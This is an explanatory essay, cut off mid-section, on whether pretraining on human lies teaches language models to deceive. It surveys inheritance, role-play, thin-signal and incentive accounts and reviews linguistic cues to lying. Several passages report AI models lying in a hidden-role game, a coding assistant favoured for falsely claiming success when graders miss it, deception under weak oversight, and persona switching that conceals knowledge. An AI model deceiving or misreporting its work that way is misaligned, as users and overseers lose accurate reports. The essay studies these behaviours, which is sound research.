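# What Pretraining on Human Deceptive Text Teaches Language Models About Lying

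## How human lies enter training text and what a model could learn from them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text that people have written. Some of that text is dishonest, such as fake reviews, fraudulent emails and bluffs in games. It also includes novels about liars and manuals on how to spot them. Researchers have asked whether models learn ways of deceiving from this text that carry over to new situations, and whether the traces that human liars leave in their writing could help catch a model that lies. Both questions require a clear definition of lying, because a model can produce a false sentence for reasons unrelated to deception.

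### Lies, errors and misleading truths

Under the most widely accepted definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement to someone else while believing it false and intending the other person to believe it. The statement can be true. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger have collected several corpora that define deception by what the writer believes. Their paper *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) gives the example of someone who writes "The Earth revolves around the Sun" without believing it, in order to look informed. The sentence is deceptive even though it is true. A false statement, in turn, is not a lie if the speaker believes it. In the encyclopedia's example, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The enemy has none, but George is not lying,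 because he thinks it does.

A misleading truth is harder to classify. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Mary believes what she said, so she has not lied, but she is clearly trying to deceive John. She wants him to conclude that she has not seen Valentino, which she knows is false. A test that only compares a writer's claims with the writer's beliefs would count her answer as honest. Deception in this wider sense means intentionally causing a false belief, or trying to, through a lie, a misleading truth or an omission. Novelists and actors are not normally deceiving anyone, because they do not intend their audience to take the story as fact.

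Training text also contains plain errors, which language models readily repeat. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of how often models give false answers to questions, uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for mistakes that models copy from people, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, counts this as a kind of deception because a model that imitates text instead of seeking the truth will systematically cause false beliefs. That definition seems too broad. Whoever typed the knuckle myth into a forum probably believed it, so a model that repeats it has learned from a mistake. Counting mistakes as deception makes it impossible to ask what models learn from lies in particular.

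Applying a belief-based definition to a model requires a proxy for what the model believes. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, use consistency. Suppose a user asks which company developed the first commercial microprocessor, then asks again after mentioning a loyalty to AMD. A model that answers AMD both times is mistaken, and one whose answers vary randomly is guessing. But a model that answers Intel the first time and AMD the second looks deceptive, because it gave the right answer before the user mentioned AMD. This is a reasonable working test, though a model may also contradict itself because one version of a question is too hard for it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also measure whether the errors lean in one direction.

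### How a model learns from text

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model works through a huge corpus piece by piece. The pieces, called tokens, are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure compares this forecast with the token that actually follows. The penalty at position *t* is

loss = −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

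or in words, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real next token, given everything before it. If that probability was 0.4, the penalty is about 0.9; if it was 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers a little so as to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Models pick up a great many truths in this way, because knowing how the world works often helps to predict what people write about it. But nothing in the formula refers to truth, or to what the writer believed.

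This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies and has no settled character of its own. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of fully open models. Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage follows on 100 billion more, which the developers chose to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and then a stage on long documents. Post-training uses example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Olmo's developers deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining, so even the base model has seen some assistant-like text. Anyone who compares a base model with its assistant version to find out where a habit of lying came from needs to account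 for this earlier exposure.

### Deceptive text in known corpora

Deceptive text reaches a corpus in three forms. Unmarked lies, such as a fake review on a travel site or a fraudulent email in an archive, carry no sign that they are lies. Exposed lies appear alongside the truth, as in a novel that tells the reader about the con, a court's account of a fraud, or the record of a bluffing game that ends by revealing the roles. The third form is writing about lying, which may contain no lies itself. It includes psychology textbooks, advice columns, and stories and research papers about deceptive AI. One document can mix the forms. For example, *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) includes both speeches in which AI models lied about their role in a game and an analysis of those lies.

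The usual example of unmarked lies is Enron's email. Enron was an American company that went bankrupt in 2001 after its systematic accounting fraud came to light, and its employees' messages became public after the investigation. *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships* (2020) uses 287,098 messages between 9,706 employees from 2000 and 2001. The emails are also in the Pile, an 825-gibibyte English training corpus with 22 sources. In *The Pile* (2021), Gao, Biderman and colleagues say they included the emails because hardly anything else in the corpus showed how people write email. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Jurassic-1 and GPT-NeoX among the models trained on the corpus, and the Pythia models were trained on it too. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which concerns how much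 training text a model will reproduce, uses 10,000 Enron emails as its sample of Pythia's training data.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call the Enron emails a "direct pathway" by which models may have learned deceptive patterns. This is a conjecture, and to my reader's eye it should look like a thin one: 

the emails make up 0.14% of the Pile by Gao and colleagues' count (DeLeeuw and colleagues give 0.16%), and a message does not become fraudulent because it came from a fraudulent company. Office email is presumably mostly meetings, contracts and lunch. DeLeeuw and colleagues offer no count of the deceptive messages, and no experiment that removes the emails to see what changes.

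The Pile contains far more text of the kind in which lies are exposed. Court opinions make up 6.12% of it, over forty times the share of Enron's email, and a judgment in a fraud case usually sets out the false statement, what the defendant knew and who relied on it. Books and subtitles add about 16.5%, though the largest part, a collection called Books3, mixes fiction with nonfiction. Philosophy papers, a few of them presumably about lying, make up 0.38%. These figures are only upper limits on how much text involving deception each source could contribute.

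Later corpora draw mostly on the open web, where the mix looks different. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text by format. They also worked out what two quality filters would keep: FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext, which favours pages that resemble a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

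| Format | Cleaned web text | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |

User reviews alone make up 1.9% of the text, or nearly four billion tokens, and an unknown fraction of them are fake. The unfiltered text contains as much creative writing as user reviews, but text filtered with FineWeb-Edu contains about six times as much creative writing as reviews, and text filtered with DCLM-fasttext over four times as much. A developer who filters only for quality may therefore also shift the balance from lies presented as truth towards lies within stories.

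Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most current models. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but Ettinger and colleagues point out that the ones researchers usually use for reinforcement learning experiments come without their pretraining data. DeLeeuw and colleagues concede that they cannot confirm their point about Enron across models, because most commercial laboratories don't publish a list of what they train on. The public generally cannot find out whether a given commercial model was trained on the Enron emails, or how many fake reviews were in its training data.

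### The same fake review, met twice

Suppose a hotel owner pays someone who has never visited to write, "We spent our anniversary at the Harbourview and the staff could not have been kinder." The review appears on a travel site among genuine ones, with nothing to mark it as paid. When the model reaches "could not have been", training rewards it for giving "kinder" a high probability, just as it would if a real guest had written the sentence. The writer's honesty matters to the prediction only if honest and paid reviewers tend to write differently. If they do, a model that recognizes early which kind of review it is reading will predict the rest better.

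In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that something like this happens with truthfulness in general. They hypothesize that truthful and untruthful groups of authors each share certain features, and that a model learns a persona from these features, roughly a character whose words it is predicting. A model could then come to treat fake reviews as a type of text without anyone labelling one, though it would still have learned nothing about the owner or the money.

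Suppose a newspaper investigation quotes the same review in full and goes on: "The author had never set foot in the hotel. The owner had paid her five dollars." To predict "never", the model has to connect the review with earlier hints of fraud in the article. Keeping track of who wanted readers to believe what helps it predict who paid. Unlike the review on the travel site, the article pushes the model to represent the lie from the outside, including what the writer knew and why she wrote it, because good predictions depend on this.

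However, the exposure does not cancel the earlier lesson, because the article still quotes the review and training still rewards the model for predicting the quoted words one token at a time. Since the model reads from left to right, an exposure that follows the quotation cannot change how the model predicts it. An exposure that comes first can, but then the model learns how a fake review reads after someone has announced one, which is what it would need to write one on request.

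*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested whether a warning keeps a model from absorbing the text that follows it. The researchers fine-tuned models, which means training them further on a narrower set of texts, using 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that a drug's contested approval had been unanimous. In one variant, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, the notice also pointed out which parts were false. The notices weakened belief in the most outlandish claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked. Only one method prevented belief in both plausible and outlandish claims. The researchers trained the models on conversations that included an instruction to pretend the falsehood was true, then removed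 the instruction for the test.

The claim that the hotel's staff are kind is plausible, so by analogy a model might learn a slightly more favorable view of the Harbourview from the exposé. The analogy is loose because a single article in pretraining has far less influence than thousands of documents repeating one claim, and because the experiment concerned beliefs about the world, not willingness to lie.

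### Facts, style, strategy and disposition

A model that has met the review in both settings could have learned several things from it. It might have learned facts about lying, such as that businesses buy reviews, that the people who write them have motives, and that readers tend to trust a stranger's account. Exposés, court opinions and textbooks contain many such facts. It might also have learned the style of lies, such as how a fake review or a fraudulent email sounds. Examples that are not labeled as deceptive are enough to teach this, as long as they differ at all from honest text.

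A deceptive strategy goes beyond style because it bases the choice of words on a goal and a guess about what the reader believes. For example, a paid hotel reviewer might complain about the breakfast so that the praise sounds fair. Fiction and trial reports explain this kind of reasoning, while a lie that isn't identified as one shows only the resulting words. Finally, a model might acquire a disposition to deceive, meaning a tendency to use what it has learned without being asked when giving someone a false belief would serve some goal.

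A fraud investigator can know the facts, style and strategies of deception and still be scrupulously honest. Similarly, a model's skill at writing a fake review on request is not evidence that it is disposed to deceive. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text as its writer would, with more lies if the writer has been lying and candour if the writer has been candid. Determining whether any of this becomes a tendency of the assistant that post-training later produces requires a different kind of evidence.

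DeLeeuw and colleagues' game shows how easily an experiment can miss the difference between knowing how to lie and being disposed to lie. They cast 38 models as a secret Fascist leader in a game of hidden roles, when the other players demand to know the leader's party. Every model lied at least once. The prompt never orders a lie, but it opens by telling the model to play ruthlessly to win. The researchers accept that this rules out any claim about spontaneous deception, meaning lies that nothing in the prompt calls for. The models clearly knew how to use lying as a strategy, but evidence of a disposition would require them to keep lying in a version of the game without that instruction.

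## Four views of what models take from human lies

Suppose researchers reran the game without the order to play ruthlessly, and the models still lied about their party. Three views of where a model's deception comes from would explain this differently. On the inheritance view, the models are repeating habits from human text. On the role view, they are playing a secret leader the way a novelist would write one. On the incentive view, they are lying because an honest answer would lose the election. A fourth view, thin signal, comes from research on human liars. Its holders doubt that lies in text have enough in common for a model to learn any general habit from them. Few researchers hold only one view, and DeLeeuw and colleagues argue for two in the same paper. But the views lead to different expectations about most experiments.

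### Habits inherited from the corpus

The inheritance view is that a model learns how people lie and later reuses what it learned, much as it reuses their grammar. DeLeeuw and colleagues state this most directly, describing a "direct pathway" by which models pick up deceptive patterns, strategies and the linguistic markers of dishonesty from the Enron emails.

The view does not depend on Enron. Pretraining teaches models many skills that no developer set out to teach, such as rhyming or drafting a lease, because people's writing displays them. People also deceive readers in writing, so on this view models learn that too. Skilled lies may even be overrepresented in the corpus. Travel sites presumably delete the clumsy fake reviews they spot, so the fakes that reach the corpus are more likely to be convincing.

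This view holds that models inherit both the strategies and the wording of human lies, but one claim could be true without the other. A model might learn the paid reviewer's trick of complaining about the breakfast but word the complaint differently from any human liar. Only inherited wording would help to catch a lying model. For example, if dishonest people tend to avoid "I" and models have copied the habit, a program that counts pronouns could flag lying models as well as lying people.

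The most doubtful step is from exposure to deceptive text to the use of deception. A model that had learned to predict fraudulent emails would have to apply that habit outside such texts to mislead a customer who asked about a refund. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't describe how that would happen, and they treat the question as open. They want developers to publish lists of their training data, or let independent auditors see them, so that researchers can find out whether models learn deception from examples or develop it as they become more capable.

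### Models as players of many parts

The role view begins with an account of how the text in a corpus came about. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes an author who has beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be. From these the author forms an intention I to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance U:

(B, D) ~ p(beliefs, desires)

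I ~ p(intention | B, D)

U ~ p(utterance | I)

The sign ~ means "drawn from". A model is trained only on U, but inferring the rest helps it predict what comes next. For example, hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, so a model predicting a text that presents the best evidence for this can't just repeat what most people write about rutabagas. It has to infer what else a person with that belief would think.

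Andreas illustrates the point with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and a third believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single, unnamed author. A model trained on the whole encyclopedia has no coherent beliefs, because one article it produces may contradict the next. But to continue an article well, it must infer from the opening lines which kind of author is writing, so it learns to write as each kind.

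A liar fits easily into this scheme as an author whose utterances depart from their beliefs (B) because their desires (D) include making the reader believe something false. A model could then lie when it continues that author's text and tell the truth when it continues an honest author's. Andreas claims only that models sometimes infer, approximately, the beliefs and aims behind a text.

The personas that Joshi and colleagues propose are groups of similar authors. One persona might cover both the BBC and the *New York Times*, which share many beliefs and a formal style. A model that has learned the persona can apply what it learned about one member to a source that rarely appears in its training data. Joshi and colleagues expect this to work only if truthful authors' writing has features in common. They allow that these features may be superficial, or that a few labelled examples, such as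 pages on fact-checking sites, help the model to sort the rest. They study truthfulness rather than lying, and they count plausible misinformation as untruthful whether or not its author believed it. The account extends to lies only if liars, too, have something in common that a model can detect.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) gave the role view a vocabulary for chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They separate the simulator, the model together with the procedure that picks its words, from the simulacra, the characters it produces. A conversation narrows the range of possible characters without the model ever choosing one. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot agrees to think of an object but doesn't have to fix on one at the start. It can give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones and name any object that still fits at the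 end.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a model cannot literally lie, because it has no beliefs or intentions of its own, but that a character it plays can lie in a sense. They imagine a base model prompted to play a dishonest dealer who sells used cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play the dealer well, the model has to mislead the first buyer about the age and the second about the mileage, so it has to keep track of what each buyer knows. This takes much more than copying the phrases liars use. It also means that one person could expose the dealer by posing as both buyers and comparing the answers. A buyer who overpays is still harmed, even though the dealer is only a role.

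Their argument concerns base models, and they say it is unclear how well it survives further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend it to the assistants that people use. The three work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They propose that pretraining teaches a model a large cast of characters and that post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example serves as evidence about who this character is. In its strictest form the idea amounts to Bayes' rule:

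p(character | answer) ∝ p(answer | character) × p(character)

A developer who wants an assistant to keep its system prompt (the instructions placed before every conversation) secret could train it to say that it can't share the prompt, or to pretend it doesn't know it. Marks and colleagues advise against the pretence because it is a lie, and the model may infer that the Assistant is the sort of character who lies. To use invented numbers, suppose the model starts with a 95% probability that the Assistant is honest and a 5% probability that it lies when convenient. Suppose also that an honest character would feign ignorance 1% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time. After one example of feigned ignorance, the probability that the Assistant is dishonest rises to about 72%. Real training moves in much smaller steps, and Marks and colleagues consider a strict Bayesian reading of training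 somewhat too strong, but they expect a shift in this direction.

They also expect the model's internal state when the Assistant deceives someone to resemble its state when it processes text about human deception, which would give developers plenty of examples to study. Because the Assistant is an AI, they expect the model to draw on the AI characters in its corpus, including bad ones such as HAL 9000. They therefore recommend adding stories about AI systems that behave admirably.

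The role view explains a deployed assistant only if the Assistant's character accounts for most of what the system does, and Marks and colleagues are unsure that it does. They describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, that has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between characters. The switching could serve a purpose that none of the characters has, so a developer could understand the Assistant perfectly and still fail to foresee some of the system's deception.

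### Lies that leave no general mark

Velutharambath and colleagues study human liars and ask whether anyone can detect deception from text alone. They suspect that earlier detectors succeeded largely because of how researchers collected the data. Some collections take honest reviews from a real website and pay people to write the fake ones. A program can then score well by distinguishing the site's customers from the paid writers, even if it has learned nothing about lying. Such a program would have no basis for detecting lies in emails or in reviews by other people.

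Another, deeper reason to expect little is that the writer's belief isn't on the page. If two people write the same sentence about the Earth's orbit, one sincerely and one not, nothing in the sentence shows who was sincere. Liars also generally want to sound honest. Velutharambath and colleagues add that culture affects how people write, so a phrase that suggests lying in one place may be polite in another.

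They don't apply the argument to pretraining, but it carries over, and information theory shows how. Let X be a document and H the fact of whether its writer was honest. If someone told a model H in advance, the model's total penalty on the document would fall, on average, by

I(X; H) = uncertainty about X − uncertainty about X once H is known

This is the mutual information between the text and the writer's honesty, which also limits how well any detector can work from the text. Suppose the best possible detector could sort an equal mix of lies and truths correctly only 55% of the time. Then a document would contain at most a tenth of a bit of information about honesty, and knowing H would reduce the penalty over the whole text by at most about 0.07 nats. By comparison, a single token to which the model gives a probability of 0.4 adds about 0.9 nats to the penalty. Pretraining would therefore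 do little to make a model track honesty through wording, although a tiny gain might still be worth learning when it recurs over billions of documents.

Models could still learn many patterns specific to one setting, such as how paid reviewers describe hotel lobbies. They could also learn theories of how liars write from textbooks and advice columns, whether or not the theories are correct. One such theory is that liars keep their sentences simple because lying is hard work. When a user asks for a convincing lie, or asks whether a text is honest, the model may apply such a theory instead of anything it has learned from actual lies.

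The weak point of the thin-signal view is the inference that, because lies are hard to detect, there is little to learn about lying. Velutharambath and colleagues study isolated texts by writers whose beliefs the reader can't check. But when a lie is exposed, the reader learns what the liar believed, and a record of a long negotiation may show a speaker telling two people different things. A model can learn strategy from such text even if the wording of lies doesn't distinguish them from honest statements. The thin-signal view therefore seems much stronger as a claim about style than about strategy.

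### Deception that pays

On the incentive view, goals and rewards supply the motive for deception, and human text provides only the means. *AI Deception*, a 2025 survey led by researchers at Peking University (not the 2023 survey with the same main title), sets out this view at length. It names three conditions for deception: an incentive, the ability to deceive and a trigger in the surroundings, such as a gap in supervision. It describes deception as often "incentivized by default" in systems whose goals differ from their developers', because hiding those goals can bring a higher reward.

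This could happen without malice on anyone's part. Suppose a coding assistant in training has failed to fix a bug. An honest report of failure earns a reward of 0.2, while a false claim of success earns 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if not. If the grader catches a fraction q of the false claims, lying earns 1 − q on average, which is more than 0.2 whenever the grader catches fewer than 80% of them. Training that raises the average reward will then favour the lie. The assistant needs human text to learn to write a plausible report, but that text doesn't have to include any dishonest reports.

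Machines deceived people for gain before language models existed. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points to old poker programs, which could raise their expected winnings by misrepresenting a hand. Marks and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, concede the related point that goal-directed behaviour in general doesn't require human characters to imitate, since neural networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone, without copying human games.

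The incentive to deceive can also come from the task. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts a model's output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of something the model could have drawn from its training data or context, and if it would help accomplish the prompt's instructions when a credulous reader acts on it. The deception therefore serves a goal set by the user or developer. DeLeeuw and colleagues similarly built an incentive into their game. Its rules forbid lying in speeches, but they add that nobody enforces the ban and that the incoming president can pardon offenders. Despite their conjecture about training data, they conclude that strategic deception is a product of reward-seeking under weak oversight.

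*AI Deception* also requires that the misleading signal actually or potentially benefits the system that sends it. Under such definitions, deception always serves the system's goals, because nothing else counts as deception. The incentive view adds something to these definitions only if it holds that the benefit causes the behaviour, so that the deception fades when the benefit ends.

Shkolnikov's thought experiment shows why an outcome alone can't establish that a model deceives to gain an advantage. A machine flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and then denies it, which looks like a cover-up. Yet the machine would deny a trade just as often if denial brought no advantage. An experimenter would have to vary the benefit of denial and see whether the rate of denial changes. Even if it does,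 the prompt may have supplied the aim or the deceptive plan.

### Where the views combine and where they clash

According to Shkolnikov, a model's output alone cannot show where a deceptive strategy or its objective came from. He compares a model to someone reading out a misleading script. The listener is deceived, but the strategy came from the scriptwriter. A model's strategy might likewise come from its training text while its objective comes from the prompt or a reward. The inheritance and incentive explanations are therefore easy to combine, and *AI Deception* does so explicitly. It lists imitation of the training data as one source of deceptive incentives, alongside rewards that fail to capture what developers want and goals the model has generalised wrongly.

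The inheritance and incentive views conflict only over what would happen if a model had never read a lie. On a strict inheritance view, the model would stay honest, while on a strict incentive view it would learn to deceive once deception was rewarded, though perhaps more slowly than a model that had read lies.

The inheritance and role views also share most of their premises, since a model can't play a con artist without having learned how con artists behave. They differ over whether the habit of deceiving belongs only to the character, and so should fade when the context calls for an honest speaker, as in the role view, or whether some of it becomes part of how the model writes in general.

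The reward and role views can both be right about the same lie, since post-training might reward a dishonest character until that character becomes the Assistant. Marks and colleagues also describe a less obvious case. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a version of Alice who pretends not to know, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case, the user ends up with a false belief about what the system knows, but no character has lied, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics. A search for the internal signs of a lying character would find nothing.

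This case clearly separates incentive from role, because the training reward accounts for the deception and the characters only carry it out. Shanahan and colleagues, who hold that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", could still say that the model is playing roles. They would have more trouble with a model that has lasting goals of its own and picks its roles to serve them, which the strictest form of the role view rules out.

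The thin signal view conflicts with the inheritance of wording, because a model can't inherit a general verbal habit that human liars don't have. If liars' texts really have nothing in common, the condition that Joshi and colleagues set may not be met either. The role view could still hold, because a model can often identify a dishonest speaker from the situation, the speaker's motives or an earlier contradiction, without relying on style. The thin signal view doesn't conflict with the inheritance of strategies or with the incentive view.

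### What each view predicts

The views differ most usefully in the experimental results they predict. Some experiments examine a model's words, and others examine its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Marks and colleagues explicitly state their expectations about training text and internal states. Most of the other entries in the table are inferences from the arguments above, and a view has no entry of its own where those arguments don't support a prediction.

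| | Inheritance | Role | Thin signal | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do detectors of human lies work in new settings?** | Yes, if liars share verbal habits | Mainly among similar kinds of liar | No, apart from weak traces | No clear prediction |
| **How do models imitate lies?** | With the cues of real liars | In the manner of the character, including fictional ones | With the quirks of one setting, or with textbook cues | With whatever persuades the reader or grader |
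| **When do models deceive in new situations?** | When the situation resembles those in which people lie | When the context or training suggests a dishonest character | No clear prediction | When deception serves a goal and detection is unlikely |
| **What does changing the training text do?** | Removing lies reduces deception | Changing how characters behave, especially AI characters, changes the assistant | Removing unmarked lies has little effect | Changes have little lasting effect if later rewards favour deception |
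| **Can words reveal a lying model?** | Yes, through human cues | Sometimes, if it plays a recognisable liar | Not reliably | Not reliably, because rewards favour convincing lies |
| **Can activations reveal it?** | Probably, if it reuses what it learned from human lies | Yes, unless the system deceives by switching characters | Possibly, since the limit applies to text | Possibly, but they need not resemble those for human lies |

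## How lying shows in writing, and how weakly

A model can inherit the wording of human lies only if liars word things differently from honest people. Psychologists have used computers to search for such differences since at least 1974, when Knapp, Hart and Dennis ran a word-counting program on a mainframe. A cue is a measurable feature that differs on average between lies and truths. Several plausible theories explain why lying should produce cues, but most cues are tiny, and some reverse from one setting to another.

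### Why a liar might write differently

According to the cognitive load theory, lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. The reviewer paid to praise the Harbourview has to invent a stay and keep the details consistent, while a real guest can remember one. That leaves her less attention for the writing, so the theory predicts that she will write less, repeat more words and tell a simpler story. Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues (2003), in *Lying Words*, point out that a plain action such as "I walked home" is easier to make up than "Usually I take the bus, but it was such a nice day". They therefore expected liars to use more verbs of motion and fewer "exclusive" words, such as "but", "except" and "without", which separate what happened from what didn't.

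The emotional distancing theory attributes changes in a liar's language to discomfort instead of effort. A liar may feel guilty, or may have no personal stake in the story, and so keep herself out of it. The theory therefore predicts that liars use "I", "me" and "my" less often and use more words for negative emotions. It fits a suspect denying a theft better than it fits the reviewer, who may feel no guilt about writing a few false sentences about a hotel.

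Reality monitoring began as a theory of how people tell their own memories from things they have imagined. A memory of a real event contains sights, sounds, places and times, while a memory of an imagined event contains traces of the thinking that produced it. Deception researchers applied this to other people's stories and predicted that lies would contain fewer sensory and contextual details and more signs of reasoning. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, accepts the first prediction but reverses the second, predicting fewer signs of reasoning in lies because remembering also involves reasoning. For example, an honest witness might say, "I know it was the day before Easter because Good Friday was my birthday."

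The verifiability approach assumes that liars face a dilemma, because details make a story convincing but somebody might check them. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) gives the example of a suspect whose claim to have been alone in her kitchen is harder to disprove than a claim to have been on the number 25 bus. The approach therefore predicts that liars will give fewer checkable details and more uncheckable ones than truth-tellers. A meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) of 28 comparisons found that truth-tellers did give moderately more checkable details, but liars did not give more uncheckable ones. Brennen and Magnussen are cautious even about the first result, because most of the studies were too small and the theory's originators co-wrote many of those with the largest effects.

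The cognitive load and verifiability theories both predict that lies will lack detail. On the load theory, liars have trouble producing detail, while on the verifiability theory they deliberately leave it out because it could be checked. More time to write should make detail easier to produce, but it shouldn't change a liar's decision to leave it out. This matters for training text because people who post fake reviews or send fraudulent emails can usually take their time.

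Information manipulation theory describes deception as secretly violating people's expectations that a speaker in conversation will give enough information and that it will be true, relevant and clear. It does not assume that liars feel strain or guilt. Mary's reply about Valentino's mononucleosis was true, but she withheld the one fact John wanted. The theory predicts omissions, evasions and vagueness. A program that counts words would miss many of these, because someone has to know about the date to notice that Mary left it out.

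Several of these theories depend on the liar having limited attention, a conscience or memories of lived events, and it is far from clear that a language model has anything like these.

### Three influential studies

Newman and colleagues tested their predictions on 568 texts from 287 students in five experiments. In three of them, students argued for both their real view on abortion and the opposite view, on video, at a keyboard or by hand. In another, students described their friends as people they disliked, and vice versa. In the last, half the students took a dollar from a book, and all the students then denied taking it to an interrogator.

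The researchers ran every text through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that compares each word with a dictionary of more than 2,000 words and reports what percentage of the text falls into each of 72 categories. They dropped categories that reflected the topic, such as religion or death, along with those that were too rare or depended on how the speech was transcribed, which left 29. They fitted a formula to four of the five experiments, used it to predict who was lying in the fifth, and repeated this for each experiment in turn. The formulas classified 67% of the texts correctly when the topic stayed the same and 61% overall, compared with 50% for guessing. As predicted, the liars referred to themselves less, used more negative emotion words and told simpler stories. They also referred less to other people.

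In the same year, DePaulo and colleagues published *Cues to Deception*, a meta-analysis of 158 cues in gestures and voice as well as words. Most of the cues had no reliable link with lying. The typical difference between lies and truths was only a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual statements vary around their average. Lies and truths were almost equally long across 49 estimates, which is a reason for caution about the load theory.

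Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) seemed to find much stronger traces of lying in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They compared 400 TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels with 400 that online workers were paid to invent. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) report in *When lies are mostly truthful* that a classifier combining LIWC categories with the frequencies of words and short phrases reached 89.8% accuracy. But real customers wrote one set and paid workers wrote the other, which is the kind of mismatch that worries Velutharambath and colleagues, so the 89.8% doesn't show how much of the difference comes from lying.

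### What the pooled results show

Hauch's meta-analysis, which also appeared as a journal article titled *Are computers effective lie detectors?*, covers 79 cues from 44 studies that used software to count them. It expresses each difference as a standardised effect size, Hedges's g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, this is

g = (average in truths − average in lies) / standard deviation

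A positive g means a feature is more common in truths, and a negative g means it is more common in lies. Psychologists usually call a g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Cue | g | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of content words | 0.48 | Lies less varied, as the load theory predicts |
| Number of words | 0.24 | Lies shorter, as the load theory predicts |
| Exclusive words | 0.24 | Fewer in lies, as the load theory predicts |
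| Words about hearing | 0.17 | Fewer in lies, as reality monitoring predicts |
| All first-person pronouns | 0.14 | Fewer in lies, as distancing predicts |
| Tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.13 | Fewer in lies, against Hauch's prediction |
| Words about time | 0.03 | No reliable difference |
| Words about space | −0.04 | No reliable difference |
| "I", "me", "my" | −0.06 | No reliable difference |
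| Third-person pronouns | −0.10 | More in lies, as distancing predicts |
| Negations ("no", "never") | −0.15 | More in lies, as predicted |
| Anger words | −0.27 | More in lies, as predicted |

Cognitive load fits these results best, although the figure for varied vocabulary comes from only seven studies, after Hauch excluded two with unusual results. Reality monitoring fits them poorly. This may be partly due to the method, because having a program count words like "around" and "hour" is a poor way to judge whether a story is set convincingly in a time and place.

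The result for "I" is more surprising, because avoiding it is probably the best-known verbal cue to lying. Across 22 studies, the average difference was close to zero, but individual results ran from −1.00 to 0.61, with liars avoiding "I" in some studies and using it far more than truth-tellers in others. The small effect for all first-person pronouns together appears only after Hauch excludes one study in which liars used far more of them.

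The 1,093 effect sizes in the analysis averaged −0.01. Ignoring direction, they averaged 0.26, which Hauch treats as the most the cues could have averaged if every effect had gone the way the theories predicted. That figure is too high, because chance alone produces differences in small samples. The median study had 103 texts, and at that size a cue with no real effect would still show a difference of roughly 0.16 on average, in one direction or the other.

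Selective publication may inflate the figures further. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that many published effects are greatly exaggerated, because journals prefer positive results and many cues have been tested in only a few small studies. Brennen and Magnussen add that the more often researchers have studied a cue, the less useful it has looked. Hauch thinks publication bias is unlikely to threaten her conclusions, because unpublished studies found larger effects for 7 of the 12 cues that differed between published and unpublished studies. But seven of the studies in her analysis reported only their significant results, so their null findings are missing whether or not the studies were published. The figures in the table are probably somewhat too high, though it is hard to know by how much.

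### From effect size to accuracy

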